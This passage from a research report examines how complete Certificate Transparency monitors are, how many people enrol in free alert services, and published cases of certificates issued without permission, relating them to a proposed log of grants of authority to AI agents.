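The first column makes some services look worse than they were, because it counts every certificate that a service failed to return at least once. Most of SSLMate's total came from server errors on two days, each affecting one large domain, and the service reported those errors to the user. This trial allowed for SSLMate's multi-page answers and found no faults in its software.

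Delay was a more general problem. Logs usually added certificates within minutes, so the monitors caused most of it. An alert two days late would still have helped in the DigiNotar case, in which the rogue Google certificate worked for weeks, but it helps much less with certificates that expire within days. Sun and colleagues recommend a maximum delay of four days, the suggested lifetime of one type of automatically renewed certificate.

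The trial and its follow-up experiments revealed 14 possible design or implementation problems. Some services fell behind as the logs grew or did not read every log. Others misread unusual certificates, applied search rules too narrowly, limited the number of results or lost entries when they split long results into pages. A limit on results caused 75% of Entrust's gaps, all of them in 22 domains. Sun and colleagues attributed up to 94% of Facebook's gaps to splitting results into pages.

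Repeatable faults are more dangerous than random ones because an attacker can look for them. A monitor might return 99% of all certificates but never those with a certain feature. An attacker who knew this could obtain only certificates with that feature, and the monitor would return none of them.

The operators responded unevenly:

- Google fixed a parsing fault in November 2019. It also said that its service was not a monitor in the sense of the CT standard and that people should not rely on it for deep security analysis.
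- Facebook took almost ten months to fix the fault in its multi-page answers. It then introduced a limit on results, which created new gaps for some large domains.
- Censys confirmed that it had labelled some certificates wrongly as expired or unexpired, but did not answer a later report of other faults.
- Entrust did not reply.
- crt.sh did well in the trial, but in May 2022 it returned about 140 certificates too few for one large domain. The researchers found its explanation unconvincing.

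A light watcher needs about 1.2 MB of downloads and under three minutes per domain for each round of searches, so a small firm could run one. It can reveal entries that a monitor never collected, whereas the signed receipts proposed for monitors cover only certificates that a browser has sent to the monitor. But someone has to run the watcher and read its reports, and a domain owner who ignores certificate alerts is unlikely to do either.

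### What these tests could not measure

The pooled reference set omits any certificate that every service missed, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones. For the top 1,000 sites in the first study, Facebook returned 5,743 certificates that the other four services did not, and a sixth service might have added more.

Another weakness of the 2020 trial was that it treated certificates found by only one or two services as irrelevant, which could discard genuine certificates that most services miss. The rule affected only 94 certificates. The researchers explained that 52 were for email and that Facebook had misread the dates on the other 42.

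A monitor that misses a genuine certificate does the owner little harm. Because both teams counted certificates of every kind, and nearly all were presumably genuine, their figures do not measure how often a monitor would miss a false one. A false certificate might be an ordinary one from a large CA or one that an attacker had designed to escape notice.

The tests also measured searches, while many owners rely on alerts. A service might send an alert for a new certificate that its search page later fails to list, or list a certificate without sending an alert. Sun and colleagues list five alert-only services but tested none of them. One belongs to Cloudflare, which failed to notice unauthorised certificates for its own service.

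### The services in 2026

Google has suspended its search service, according to Sun and colleagues. Censys was still running in April 2026, when Valsorda announced a tool that uses its data daily (*Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, 2026). SSLMate says its policy is to read every log that Apple or Chrome lists as qualified, usable or read-only. Facebook's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* page offers searches and alerts to logged-in users, but it is unclear whether the service still works. Entrust's status is also uncertain.

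crt.sh still runs but has had trouble keeping up. In May 2026, users reported in *Crt.sh not updating*, a discussion on the Let's Encrypt forum, that it was about three weeks behind. It later cleared most of the backlog. One of the users had been relying on its feed to watch for new certificates and had seen none since about 30 April.

Monitors also have to adapt when the logs change. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt planned to close its older logs by 28 February 2026 and write only to logs with a newer download interface. A monitor that did not support the new interface would have been unable to read those logs.

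Meller (2026), in *Add CertObserver to the list of monitors*, presented a new monitor with free searches and paid alerts. CertObserver recomputes each log's root to confirm that it has received the right entries, but this check cannot show that it searches them correctly. Let's Encrypt's *Monitoring Service Options*, updated in July 2026, recommends Red Sift, which monitors up to 250 certificates for free, but states that Let's Encrypt does not guarantee the reliability of any service.

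The 2020 trial appears to be the latest systematic test of completeness. Its figures are a poor guide to how complete any one service is today, because operators have fixed some faults and the logs have grown several times larger.

### Proving that nothing is missing

A log could let customers check each answer themselves, as an alternative to testing monitors from outside. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2018) presents a design for notifications that customers can verify are complete.

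Whenever the log signs a new root, it also builds a second, smaller Merkle tree of only the latest batch of certificates. It sorts this tree by domain name with the parts reversed, so that shop.example becomes example.shop, which puts all the subdomains of a site next to one another. The log includes the root of the small tree in its signed summary.

Suppose that a batch contains certificates for four names, in this order:

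1. example.books
2. example.shop
3. example.shop.pay
4. example.toys

To notify the owner of shop.example, a service sends the second and third entries, the names in the first and fourth, and the fingerprints needed to recompute the root. The owner's software checks that the entries are in order and that the recomputed root matches the signed one. The roots would not match if the service left out the third entry. If the batch contained nothing for shop.example, the service would prove this by showing that example.books and example.toys were next to each other.

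With ordinary alerts, an owner who receives nothing cannot tell whether there is no new certificate or the monitor missed one. This design solves that problem by giving the owner a proof for every update, even when there is nothing to report. The updates can also carry consecutive numbers so that the owner's software can detect a missing one.

Dahlberg and Pulls studied one of Google's busiest logs, which typically added about 23,000 certificates an hour. An owner would download about 33 MB per update by reading the log directly, or about 1 KB by receiving a proof. One processor core could generate 288 million proofs an hour.

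The owner no longer has to trust the service that sends the notifications, but at least one honest party still has to check that the log built the small tree correctly. Log users also need a way to detect whether the log has shown different users different roots. The proof covers only delivery, so the owner still has to recognise a false certificate.

There is no sign that anyone has deployed the design for website certificates. It needs a feature of the second version of the CT standard, and in 2018 Dahlberg and Pulls knew of no log that ran even a draft of that version. Browsers still use the first version, according to Encryption Consulting. A new grant log would not depend on browsers and could include the second tree from the start. It would have to disguise the names, however, because each proof reveals the neighbouring entries. Revealing them matters little for public websites, but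 in a grant log with undisguised names, a proof would show Ruth Adler the names of two other people who had given authority to an AI agent.

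## Sign-up figures: how many people watch when a service is offered

A monitor can warn only owners who have signed up. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, has emailed certificate alerts to subscribing customers since 2019. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the alerts were on for more than 650,000 customer domains by around August 2026.

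The alerts are free on every plan but off by default. An owner has to open a settings page, turn the feature on and add an email address, according to Cloudflare's documentation. Cloudflare told customers in its launch post, *Introducing Certificate Transparency Monitoring*, that "the best person to audit your certificates is you."

### The share of Cloudflare domains with alerts

Take-up is the share of eligible domains that have alerts. Cloudflare does not appear to have published the number of eligible domains. Its *Transparency Report H2 2025* mentions only "millions of websites".

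Another company post, *Automatically Secure* (2025), reports that Cloudflare had upgraded the encryption settings of more than 6 million customer domains by September 2025. If Cloudflare still had at least that many customer domains in August 2026, take-up was no more than about 11%. The true share is probably well below that, because the 6 million excludes every domain that needed no upgrade and most of Cloudflare's largest customers, who had not yet joined the upgrade scheme.

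The worked example of detection assumed, for illustration, that monitors watch 10% of names. Cloudflare's alerts may cover a smaller share of its customers' domains. The number of people involved is smaller than the number of domains, since one customer can own many.

### Routine renewals and the customer who stopped reading

Cloudflare automatically renews the certificates it obtains for its customers, and until 2026 each renewal set off an alert. A certificate could renew every 60 days, and many sites also had backup certificates. Some alerts were for drafts that a CA had logged but never turned into final certificates. To the site owner, these looked like unexplained certificates.

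Yang and Nakarikanti admit that a suspicious certificate could look just like a routine renewal. They quote a customer who turned off the alerts for all their sites after getting too many notices about normal renewals. The customer added, "I wasn't even actually reading them by the end."

Until that customer switched the alerts off, all their sites would have counted towards Cloudflare's enrolment figure, although nobody was reading the emails. One forum post is not enough to establish how common this was, but Cloudflare took the complaint seriously enough to stop sending alerts for certificates it issued itself. The 650,000 domains are therefore mostly those whose owners signed up for the earlier, noisier version and never turned it off.

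Cloudflare still describes most alerts as routine in its documentation and asks the owner to check the domain, the issuer, the listed names and the dates. An owner who uses another CA still gets a notice at every renewal. If several customers share a certificate, the alert may also list the other customers' domains.

Skilled administrators have the same difficulty. The Tor Project staff who run servers for the Tor anonymity network call monitoring "a surprisingly hard problem" in a planning ticket titled *monitor certificate transparency logs*. One requirement is that the project's own certificate renewals don't trigger an alarm.

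### The 47-day limit

Website certificates will soon have to be renewed more often. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree the rules for issuing certificates, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstaining. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The limit falls in steps, which Helme sets out in *Shorter certificates are coming*.

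The table shows how many notices a site with one certificate would receive at each step. The last column assumes that software replaces a certificate after two-thirds of its permitted life, to leave time to fix a failed renewal.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Notices a year if each certificate runs to expiry | Notices a year if replaced after two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 1.4 |
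| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 11.7 |

The increase will be largest for owners who used to renew once a year and could treat each notice as unusual. In the earlier cost example, watching stopped being worthwhile somewhere between eight and nine notices a year. By 2029, a single certificate could produce more notices than that.

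The Forum had good reasons for the change. Certificates become less accurate with age, for instance when a domain changes hands, and CAs sometimes issue them improperly. Revocation is also unreliable, whereas expiry is automatic.

A shorter lifetime therefore protects owners who never check a log, though it makes checking more tedious for those who do. But 47 days is still long enough for a serious attack. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate 50 days after the first rogue certificate appeared.

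### Warnings about land

Few other services publish enough data to calculate take-up. Property Alert comes close. It is run by HM Land Registry, the government body that records land ownership in England and Wales, and sends an email when someone applies to change a property's record or makes an official search of it. A fraudster who impersonates an owner to sell or mortgage a house has to make such an application, so the alert works much like one for a false certificate.

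HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports more than 900,000 active Property Alert accounts at the end of March 2026, up 14.6% in a year. The register holds more than 27 million titles (records of individual properties), or about 30 for every account. This ratio is only a rough guide to take-up because an account can cover up to ten properties and need not belong to the owner, according to HM Land Registry's *Property Alert* page, and several people can watch the same property. The service covers about 3% of the register if most accounts watch one home, and would cover a third if every account watched ten different titles.

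The volume of alert emails cannot explain such a low number. The Land Registry handled about 4.6 million applications and 2.5 million official searches in the year, or roughly one email per title every four years. An owner who is not selling or remortgaging would usually receive even fewer.

Low risk is a more plausible explanation. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports that the agency identified 86 fraudulent applications out of 4,429,092 in 2024–25. There was about one identified fraudulent application for every 314,000 titles. The state also compensates owners who lose money through a fraudulent registration.

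The alerts sometimes work. The owners of a £360,000 bungalow learned from one that someone had applied to transfer the property. They visited and found new locks and a "For Sale" sign, and the Land Registry cancelled the application. But at the average rate of detected fraud, even a perfect alert on that bungalow would be worth little more than £1 a year. Owners who live elsewhere, as these apparently did, probably face a higher risk, and the average rate leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

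The Land Registry's Property Alert service had just over 50,000 sign-ups in December 2016, according to the press release *Over 50,000 sign up for Land Registry’s free Property Alert service* (Wired-Gov, 2016). The number has since grown about eighteenfold, and the Land Registry links the latest rise to an awareness campaign.

### Identity monitoring after a breach

Property owners have to hear about Property Alert before they can join. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, instead wrote directly to the people it wanted to protect. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had taken personnel records and background-check data. It then offered about 22.1 million people free monitoring for misuse of their identity or credit.

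By 30 September 2018, close to 3 million people, or 13%, had used the services, according to *Data Breaches*, a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. These people knew that someone had stolen their data, which is a stronger reason to watch than most domain owners have.

Enrolment depended partly on the invitation. Most people who enrolled did so in the months just after OPM notified them. Enrolment jumped again in July and August 2016, after OPM wrote to the roughly 10% of people whose first letters had gone to the wrong address. Some of the people who had not enrolled before then had probably never received the offer.

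Sign-up rates also differed between OPM's two contracts for the services. FedScoop reported that, according to a GAO official, about 25% of people had signed up under one contract and about 12% under the other by December 2016.

### Reports on email sent in a domain's name

Domain owners can also request reports on email that uses their name. They do this through DMARC, a standard for publishing instructions to mail services that receive messages apparently from the domain. The instructions can include an address for the reports, which usually arrive daily and help the owner spot forged mail.

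*The D(M)ARC side of the email reporting system* (APNIC, 2024) describes a scan of 280.3 million active domains that found DMARC instructions on 15.9 million. That is 5.7% by these counts, although the post prints 5.4%. The share that requests reports can be no higher than this, because an owner can publish the instructions without giving an address for reports. In a 2026 study, the Internet Society found that 20.7% of domains with DMARC gave no address for daily reports. If the same held for the larger scan, about 4.5% of all active domains would request them.

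Take-up is much higher in some groups. *State of DMARC 2026* (Chenard, 2026), a report by the head of the email company Palisade, found DMARC on 57,691 of 99,310 domains. Of the domains with DMARC, 20.5% requested no reports, so about 46% of the full sample did request them. The sample presumably favours established organisations, which have more to lose from forged mail and often have staff to deal with it. An average for all domains can therefore hide large differences between groups such as banks and hobbyists.

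### The figures together

The table also includes Sigstore, a free system for signing software that keeps a public log of signatures. Developers can search the log for signatures made in their name.

| Service | Eligible population | Enrolled | Take-up | Date | Opt-in or default | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare certificate alerts | At least 6 million domains | Over 650,000 domains | Below about 11% | Around August 2026 | Opt-in | Free |
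| Property Alert | Over 27 million titles | Over 900,000 accounts | About 3 accounts per 100 titles | March 2026 | Opt-in | Free |
| OPM identity monitoring | 22.1 million people | Close to 3 million people | 13% | September 2018 | Opt-in | Free |
| DMARC reports | 280.3 million domains | Fewer than 15.9 million domains | Below 5.7% | Published in 2024 | Opt-in | Free to request |
| Sigstore identity monitoring | No published count | No published count | Unknown | December 2025 | Opt-in | Free software that the user must run |

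The rows count different things (domains, accounts and people), so small differences between them mean little. But all four known figures are low, even though the services are free. The populations also differ widely in risk and amount of noise, so a flaw in one service is unlikely to explain the result.

### From enrolment to reading

Only people who enrol in a service receive its alerts, so enrolment sets an upper limit on how many people read them. The actual number is lower, but none of these providers reports how many recipients open the emails or how many would recognise a false entry.

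More principals may watch than one service's enrolment shows, because some may use another service. A Cloudflare customer might get certificate alerts from SSLMate or run SSLMate's free software. According to its documentation, Report URI watches up to three domains for free but sends email alerts only to paying customers. Hardenize introduced email notices in 2018, which were off by default (Ristić, *Certificate Transparency Notifications*, 2018). The administrators of Debian, a free operating system, use a script that checks new certificates against their own files. Nobody seems to have counted the domains watched by at least one such service, so the total could be above Cloudflare's 11%.

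The same applies to identity theft. GAO points out that people can check their own accounts and banks offer free automatic alerts, so someone who ignored OPM's offer may still have noticed a strange payment. DMARC is different because mail services send DMARC reports only to the address that the domain owner publishes. An owner who publishes no address will not receive the reports, though they may still hear about forged mail from an angry customer.

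### Opt-in and default enrolment

All five monitoring services require the principal to opt in, so they provide no direct evidence of what would happen if a provider enrolled everyone. However, two of the organisations offered something else by default.

Cloudflare used to recommend safer encryption settings to domain owners and let them decide whether to apply them. More than 2 million domains used this service over three years, but owners followed only 30% of the recommendations, even though doing so took little more than pressing a button. Cloudflare then began to test and apply the safer settings automatically, and upgraded more than 6 million domains within about a year. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the first counts recommendations and the second counts domains.

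Automatic upgrades succeed because software can do the whole job, but default alerts would still need the owner to judge each certificate. Similarly, OPM's offer automatically gave all 22.1 million people affected by the breaches insurance and access to help with restoring a stolen identity, but victims had to discover the theft before using either. Monitoring required enrolment. By September 2018 the provider had resolved about 27,000 restoration cases and paid 61 insurance claims.

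Default alerts could still be worthwhile even if people paid them much less attention. In the earlier example, 10% of names were watched and people acted correctly on half of the alerts, which gave a 3.5% chance of catching one false certificate. If a provider enrolled everyone and people acted correctly on only one in ten alerts, the chance would double to 7%. Default enrolment would do worse than opt-in only if people acted correctly on fewer than one in twenty, which is conceivable for alerts that arrive every month and are nearly always routine.

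Default enrolment is also easier when the provider already has people's contact details. A consumer group representative told GAO that identity monitoring requires people to provide more personal information when they enrol. The issuer of an AI agent's grant would normally have an account for the principal and could send alerts to the address on it without asking for more information.

### Sigstore as the closest parallel to a grant log

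Sigstore's log, Rekor, most resembles a grant log because it records what automated software does under someone else's identity. The developer of a Python package can set up a program on GitHub, a site for storing and building code, to publish each new version. The program signs a statement about the package using the identity of the developer's repository. Rekor then records which program signed and for which repository.

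An intruder who took over the publishing process could sign a malicious version with a genuine signature. The entry would still appear in Rekor, where the developer could recognise it as an unplanned release. If an intruder used Ruth Adler's account to authorise a shopping agent, she would likewise have to recognise that she had not made the grant herself.

The parallel is limited because Rekor records each signature, while a grant log would record the authority to act. Package maintainers also know far more about software than most people who use a shopping agent, so an estimate of take-up based on them would probably be too high. Property Alert's audience is a closer match, since most of its users are members of the public.

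Sigstore divides the work of monitoring in a way that a grant log might copy. Purdue University checks that nobody has altered or removed old entries, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*. It is up to developers to watch for misuse of their own identities, which they can do with a free tool called rekor-monitor. One use suggested in Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* is for developers to search for their identity when they suspect that someone has compromised their account. Such a search can show when the intrusion began, but it cannot give the first warning.

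Continuous monitoring was still being prepared for everyday use at the end of 2025. In *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits describes making rekor-monitor more reliable and adding a ready-made version that anyone with a GitHub repository can run. Developers still had to set it up themselves. A hosted service where they could enter an identity and subscribe to alerts was only a possible next step.

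## Case reports: who noticed certificates issued without permission

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for one of its best-known services. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders, even though it sends certificate alerts for hundreds of thousands of customer domains. In other published cases, the party named in the certificate noticed within an hour, or only by accident after six months. These reports can help identify where detection fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

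### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The service at 1.1.1.1 is a resolver, which takes a website's name from a device and returns the site's numerical address. Most certificates name a domain, but a resolver's certificate has to include its numerical address, because a device cannot look up names until it has reached a resolver. Someone who intercepted a device's traffic and held a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 could pose as the resolver, see which sites the user looked up and send back wrong addresses.

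Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists when Fina issued and revoked each certificate:

| Time from issue to revocation | Number of certificates |
|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 4 |
| 33 minutes | 1 |
| 19 to 42 days | 4 |
| 9 to 102 days, ending after outsiders complained | 3 |

Fina was testing its own systems. On 18 July 2025 it revoked one certificate at 07:01, issued another at 07:05, revoked that one at 07:09 and issued a third at 07:13, which stayed valid for 48 days. Fina says it discovered the problem on 4 September 2025, so the quick revocations were probably routine cleanup after tests. At least one unrevoked certificate existed for about 144 of the 564 days between the first issue and the last revocation.

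The alarm took more than two days to reach the right people at Cloudflare (times are in UTC):

- **1 September 2025, 05:23.** Someone posts about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a technology forum.
- **2 September, 04:50.** Someone reports it through HackerOne, the platform on which Cloudflare accepts security reports. Cloudflare misjudges the report and does not pass it to the right team.
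- **3 September, 02:35.** A second report arrives through HackerOne, and Cloudflare makes the same mistake.
- **3 September, 10:59.** Cloudflare's team picks up a report from a public mailing list.
- **3 September, 12:08.** Cloudflare declares an incident. Within 16 minutes it has contacted Fina and Microsoft.
- **3 September, 21:27.** Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates.
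- **4 September, 06:33.** Fina revokes the last one.

Cloudflare could have started responding about 30 hours earlier if it had handled the first HackerOne report correctly. The remaining certificates were revoked less than 20 hours after the right team learned of the problem.

The certificates probably did no harm. An attacker would have needed a certificate's private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said that the keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Microsoft's was the only major browser that trusted Fina by default. Cloudflare searched past routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, although it could not have detected an attacker directly between a user and its servers.

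### Three gaps in Cloudflare's monitoring

Cloudflare named three failures of its own. First, its system did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Second, it had not built enough filtering for the alerts, and its staff could not keep up with reviewing certificates by hand for so many names. Third, because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

These failures lowered all three terms of the detection formula. The missing alerts for numerical addresses reduced completeness, *c*, to zero for certificates like Fina's, so better filtering alone would not have revealed them. The backlog lowered *r*, the chance that someone recognises a false certificate and acts, and the domains without alerts lowered *w*, the share of names under watch.

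The certificates were easy to find once someone looked. Cloudflare had a list of the nine certificates fifteen minutes after declaring the incident. Its staff used crt.sh during the investigation. They then checked all the certificates issued for Cloudflare's names and found no other unauthorised ones.

Cloudflare operates CT logs and a monitor, so it did not fail for lack of expertise. Its main difficulty was volume, which would also be the main difficulty for a firm with thousands of AI agents.

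Detection also depended on luck, as Cloudflare acknowledged. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software that connects to resolvers does not, so it would have accepted these certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs. Perincic writes in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, the CA's incident report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, that Fina logs almost all its website certificates but omits one type used in payment services. A grant log would have the same weakness if some services accepted unlogged grants.

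Fina's internal checks also failed, because its staff regularly audited a sample of the certificates issued to customers but never examined test certificates. Fina's written rules had allowed test certificates since 2019 without specifying which addresses staff could enter. Fina banned such tests on 4 September 2025 and later added software that checks certificates for technical errors.

### Errors that strangers can recognise

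Langley argued that only a site's operator can say whether a certificate is false. The Fina certificates are a partial exception. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a message to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September, identified the three certificates that were still valid. Zhang had no access to Cloudflare's records, but knew that 1.1.1.1 was a famous address and that Fina's customers were very unlikely to control it. The certificates also listed names such as test1.hr, which nobody appeared to have registered.

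Other people quickly found more certificates that Fina should not have issued. On 4 September, Andrew Ayer of SSLMate passed on Christopher Kunz's observation that Fina had issued one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Another participant ran one search on Censys and found Fina certificates for private network addresses and for names containing spaces, both of which break the issuing rules. In its incident report, Fina counted 13 certificates, twelve for 1.1.1.1 and one for 2.2.2.2. Fina wrote to Oracle on 5 September, a day after revoking the 2.2.2.2 certificate, and nothing in the public discussion suggests that Oracle had noticed it.

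Strangers can therefore catch certificates that break a visible rule or name a famous address. Even with these clues, the first public report that Cloudflare lists came more than 18 months after the first certificate. Strangers would have had little reason to question a well-formed certificate for a village bakery's website.

### The interception of jabber.ru

The false certificates in the jabber.ru case looked much more ordinary, and someone used them to intercept private messages. Jabber.ru, also known as xmpp.ru, is a Russian chat service founded in 2000, with servers in Germany at the hosting companies Hetzner and Linode. On 16 October 2023 its administrator connected to the service and saw a message that the certificate had expired, but the certificates on the server were all up to date.

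ValdikSS (2023) reports in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* that the server was sending a valid certificate, but users were receiving a different one. Someone had placed a machine between the users and the server that decrypted the traffic and passed it on. It intercepted every connection to the port that chat programs used for one type of encrypted connection. The investigators found no signs of a break-in in the server's logs, programs or memory.

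They searched crt.sh only after that, and found six Let's Encrypt certificates that the service had never requested. The oldest dated from 18 April 2023, 181 days before the error message. The interception may have begun in April. An external scan confirmed that it was under way by 21 July, and it continued until about 19 October.

The administrator discovered the interception because the interceptors forgot to renew a certificate. Two of their certificates, one for each of the service's names, expired on 16 October. They had obtained a replacement for xmpp.ru three days earlier but none for jabber.ru. If they had renewed both, the administrator would not have seen the message, and the interception might have continued for months.

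A log alert could have reached the administrator in April, about three months before the first confirmed interception. The service apparently had no such alerts, since ValdikSS lists them among the measures that could have exposed the attack from the first day. The administrator would still have had to recognise the certificates as false. The names on them were a clue, because the genuine certificates covered all subdomains of one name, while the false ones left out the subdomains or combined both names. Checking them against the records of the script that obtained the genuine certificates would have been more reliable.

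The CA may have followed its rules throughout. In *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*, a discussion on the Let's Encrypt forum, participants note that a CA checks only who controls a domain at the time of the check. A hosting company can pass by redirecting a server's traffic. Participants also note that the chat programs did not require certificates to be logged. The evidence was in the logs because Let's Encrypt logs the certificates it issues, whether or not the receiving software requires proof of logging.

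ValdikSS believes German police required the two companies to carry out the interception, and considers a break-in at both much less likely. Neither the companies nor the German government had responded when The Record published *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*. Even if the interception was lawful, the principal had not authorised the certificates, and an alert would still have revealed them.

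The case led at least one other principal to start monitoring. Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023) reports that the operator of XMPP.is, another chat service, signed up for Cloudflare's alerts on all its important domains. The operator enrolled after the danger had become concrete, as people did with the free monitoring that followed the OPM breach.

### Forty-one hijacked domains

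The jabber.ru case became public because an administrator happened to see an error. Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, instead searched for traces of attacks that victims might never have reported. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* (2022) covers one type of attack between January 2017 and March 2021.

In this attack, the intruder takes over the account or company that manages a domain's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. The intruder can then pass a CA's check and obtain a genuine certificate. Next, the intruder sends visitors to a copy of, say, a ministry's email login page and collects their passwords. The redirection often lasts less than a day at a time. Visitors see a secure connection, and the copy can pass their traffic on to the real server so that the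 site seems to work normally.

The researchers narrowed down the candidates in five steps:

1. They used weekly scans of the internet to map which servers had presented certificates for each of more than 22 million domains.
2. They picked out domains for which a new server had appeared briefly, for no more than three months, beside a stable one.
3. They kept cases in which the new server was in a different network and country and its certificate covered a sensitive name, such as one beginning with "mail". They also kept a few domains with an otherwise very stable history. This left 8,143 domains.
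4. They compared these with historical DNS records and the CT logs. Only 1,256 merited examination by hand, and the evidence pointed to a hijack in 28.
5. They searched for other domains that had pointed to the same attackers' servers and found 13 more.

The resulting 41 domains belonged mostly to governments and infrastructure companies. The servers used against 33 of them matched those in Sea Turtle, a series of hijacks that security companies publicised in early 2019. Four others, all in Kyrgyzstan, partly matched a report by the security company Kaspersky, and the remaining four had no independent confirmation. The researchers listed a further 24 domains as targeted but probably not hijacked.

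The logs contained a suspicious certificate for 40 of the 41 domains. The remaining domain did not use encrypted connections. For some victims, the false certificate was the only one in the logs, because their genuine servers used certificates from an internal CA. These victims would have received no routine notices, so an alert about the false certificate would have stood out.

An early alert might have limited the Kyrgyz hijacks. An attacker obtained a certificate for the foreign ministry's mail server on 21 December 2020 and kept redirecting its visitors until 12 January. The same attacker redirected visitors to the government's investment portal from 28 December, and hijacked the state agency for information services in January. If the ministry had noticed the certificate within a day or two, it could have shortened its own hijack and perhaps warned the others. When one principal's monitoring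 protects others in this way, they are tempted to free ride.

### What revocation reveals about the victims

Akiwate and colleagues report that CAs revoked only four of the 40 certificates. They take this as a sign that most victims learned of the hijack only after the certificate had expired, if at all.

Four revocations out of 40 certificates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the status of most of the certificates is unknown. Let's Encrypt issued 28 of them and did not publish a list of revocations for them, so Akiwate and colleagues could not determine afterwards whether they had been revoked. Comodo issued the other 12, including the four that were revoked, so the revocation rate among certificates with a known status was one in three.

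Revocation is also an imperfect sign of awareness. An owner might discover the hijack, regain control of the domain and change every password without asking the CA to revoke anything. The researchers did not ask owners whether they had alerts or searched the logs, so the study cannot show that the owners never looked. The researchers say they did not know whether the victims were aware. They notified the owners of the eight newly identified hijacked domains and of all 24 targeted domains, but mention a lack of responses.

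Some of the hijacks did last long enough for an attentive owner to act, and the attacks continued after they were publicised in 2019. That year the US Department of Homeland Security ordered government agencies to protect their DNS records, but finding victims still depended on how carefully each organisation checked. The Kyrgyz hijacks came almost two years later.

### Google's discovery at Symantec

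Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that a CA owned by Symantec issued a precertificate for google.com on 14 September 2015 without Google's permission. Google found it in the CT logs within days and had blocked its key in Chrome by the time it published the case on 18 September. The precertificate was valid for only one day, so it may have expired before Google found it. Symantec said that it came from an internal test, and Google had no reason to think that users were at risk.

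The discovery was more valuable for what it revealed about the CA. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Symantec first disclosed 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Google then used the logs to find several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work". A further Symantec audit found 164 certificates for 76 domains, and SecurityWeek reported more than 2,400 others for unregistered domains. Mozilla dates the practice from April 2009 to September 2015, so one principal's check exposed errors the CA had been making for six years.

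Opera, the browser maker, was among the organisations whose names Symantec had used. Opera's *Misissued certificates* says the company heard about the opera.com certificates the week after Google's discovery and received the details later. Opera benefited from Google's monitoring but found nothing itself. This does not prove that Opera was inattentive. At the time, Chrome required logging only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve more thorough identity checks, so other certificates might never have entered a log.

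Opera puts the final total at 2,647, of which 2,645 came to light only after people asked questions about public information. The first clue came from the logs, and outside pressure led to most of the later discoveries.

### Facebook's alarm about its own supplier

Facebook responded fastest, in 2016. Its own monitor detected within an hour that Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for several subdomains of fb.com. The security team did not recognise the certificates and, after a few hours of investigation, traced them to an outside company that hosted some of Facebook's small promotional sites.

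Another team at Facebook had given the supplier permission to use Let's Encrypt but had not told the security team. The certificates were revoked before the supplier put them into service, and the engineers found no sign that anyone unauthorised had controlled them.

The alert and the response both worked, but the alarm was false in that part of the firm had approved the certificates. In a large firm, there may be no one who knows everything the firm has authorised. The same could easily happen with AI agents if a sales department gave an agent access to customer records and the security team saw only an unfamiliar entry in a grant log. Automatic reconciliation would raise the same false alarm unless every department entered its approvals in a shared record.

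### The cases compared

| Case | Who noticed | Route | Time from first certificate to discovery | Did the principal have alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google.com, 2015 | Google, the principal | CT logs | Four days at most | It was checking the logs; the account does not mention alerts |
| opera.com, 2015 | Symantec, after Google's enquiry | Internal review; Opera heard the following week | Unknown; the tests began in 2009 | Unknown |
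| fb.com, 2016 | Facebook, the principal | Its own monitor | Under an hour | Yes |
| 41 hijacked domains, 2017–2021 | Security companies and researchers in many cases; victims' own discoveries mostly unknown | Investigations and retrospective analysis | Unknown for most | Unknown |
| jabber.ru, 2023 | The administrator | An expired certificate | 181 days | Apparently not |
| 1.1.1.1, 2024–2025 | Outsiders | A forum post, then a mailing list | 561 days | Not for numerical addresses |
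| 2.2.2.2, 2025 | Outsiders | A search prompted by the 1.1.1.1 case | Unknown | Unknown |

The two principals known to have caught unauthorized certificates through the logs were both very large technology companies. Cloudflare, also a large technology company, missed twelve, so resources helped only where someone had set up a working monitor for the right names. None of these reports describes a small firm or an individual who received an alert and stopped an attack.

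### Missing cases

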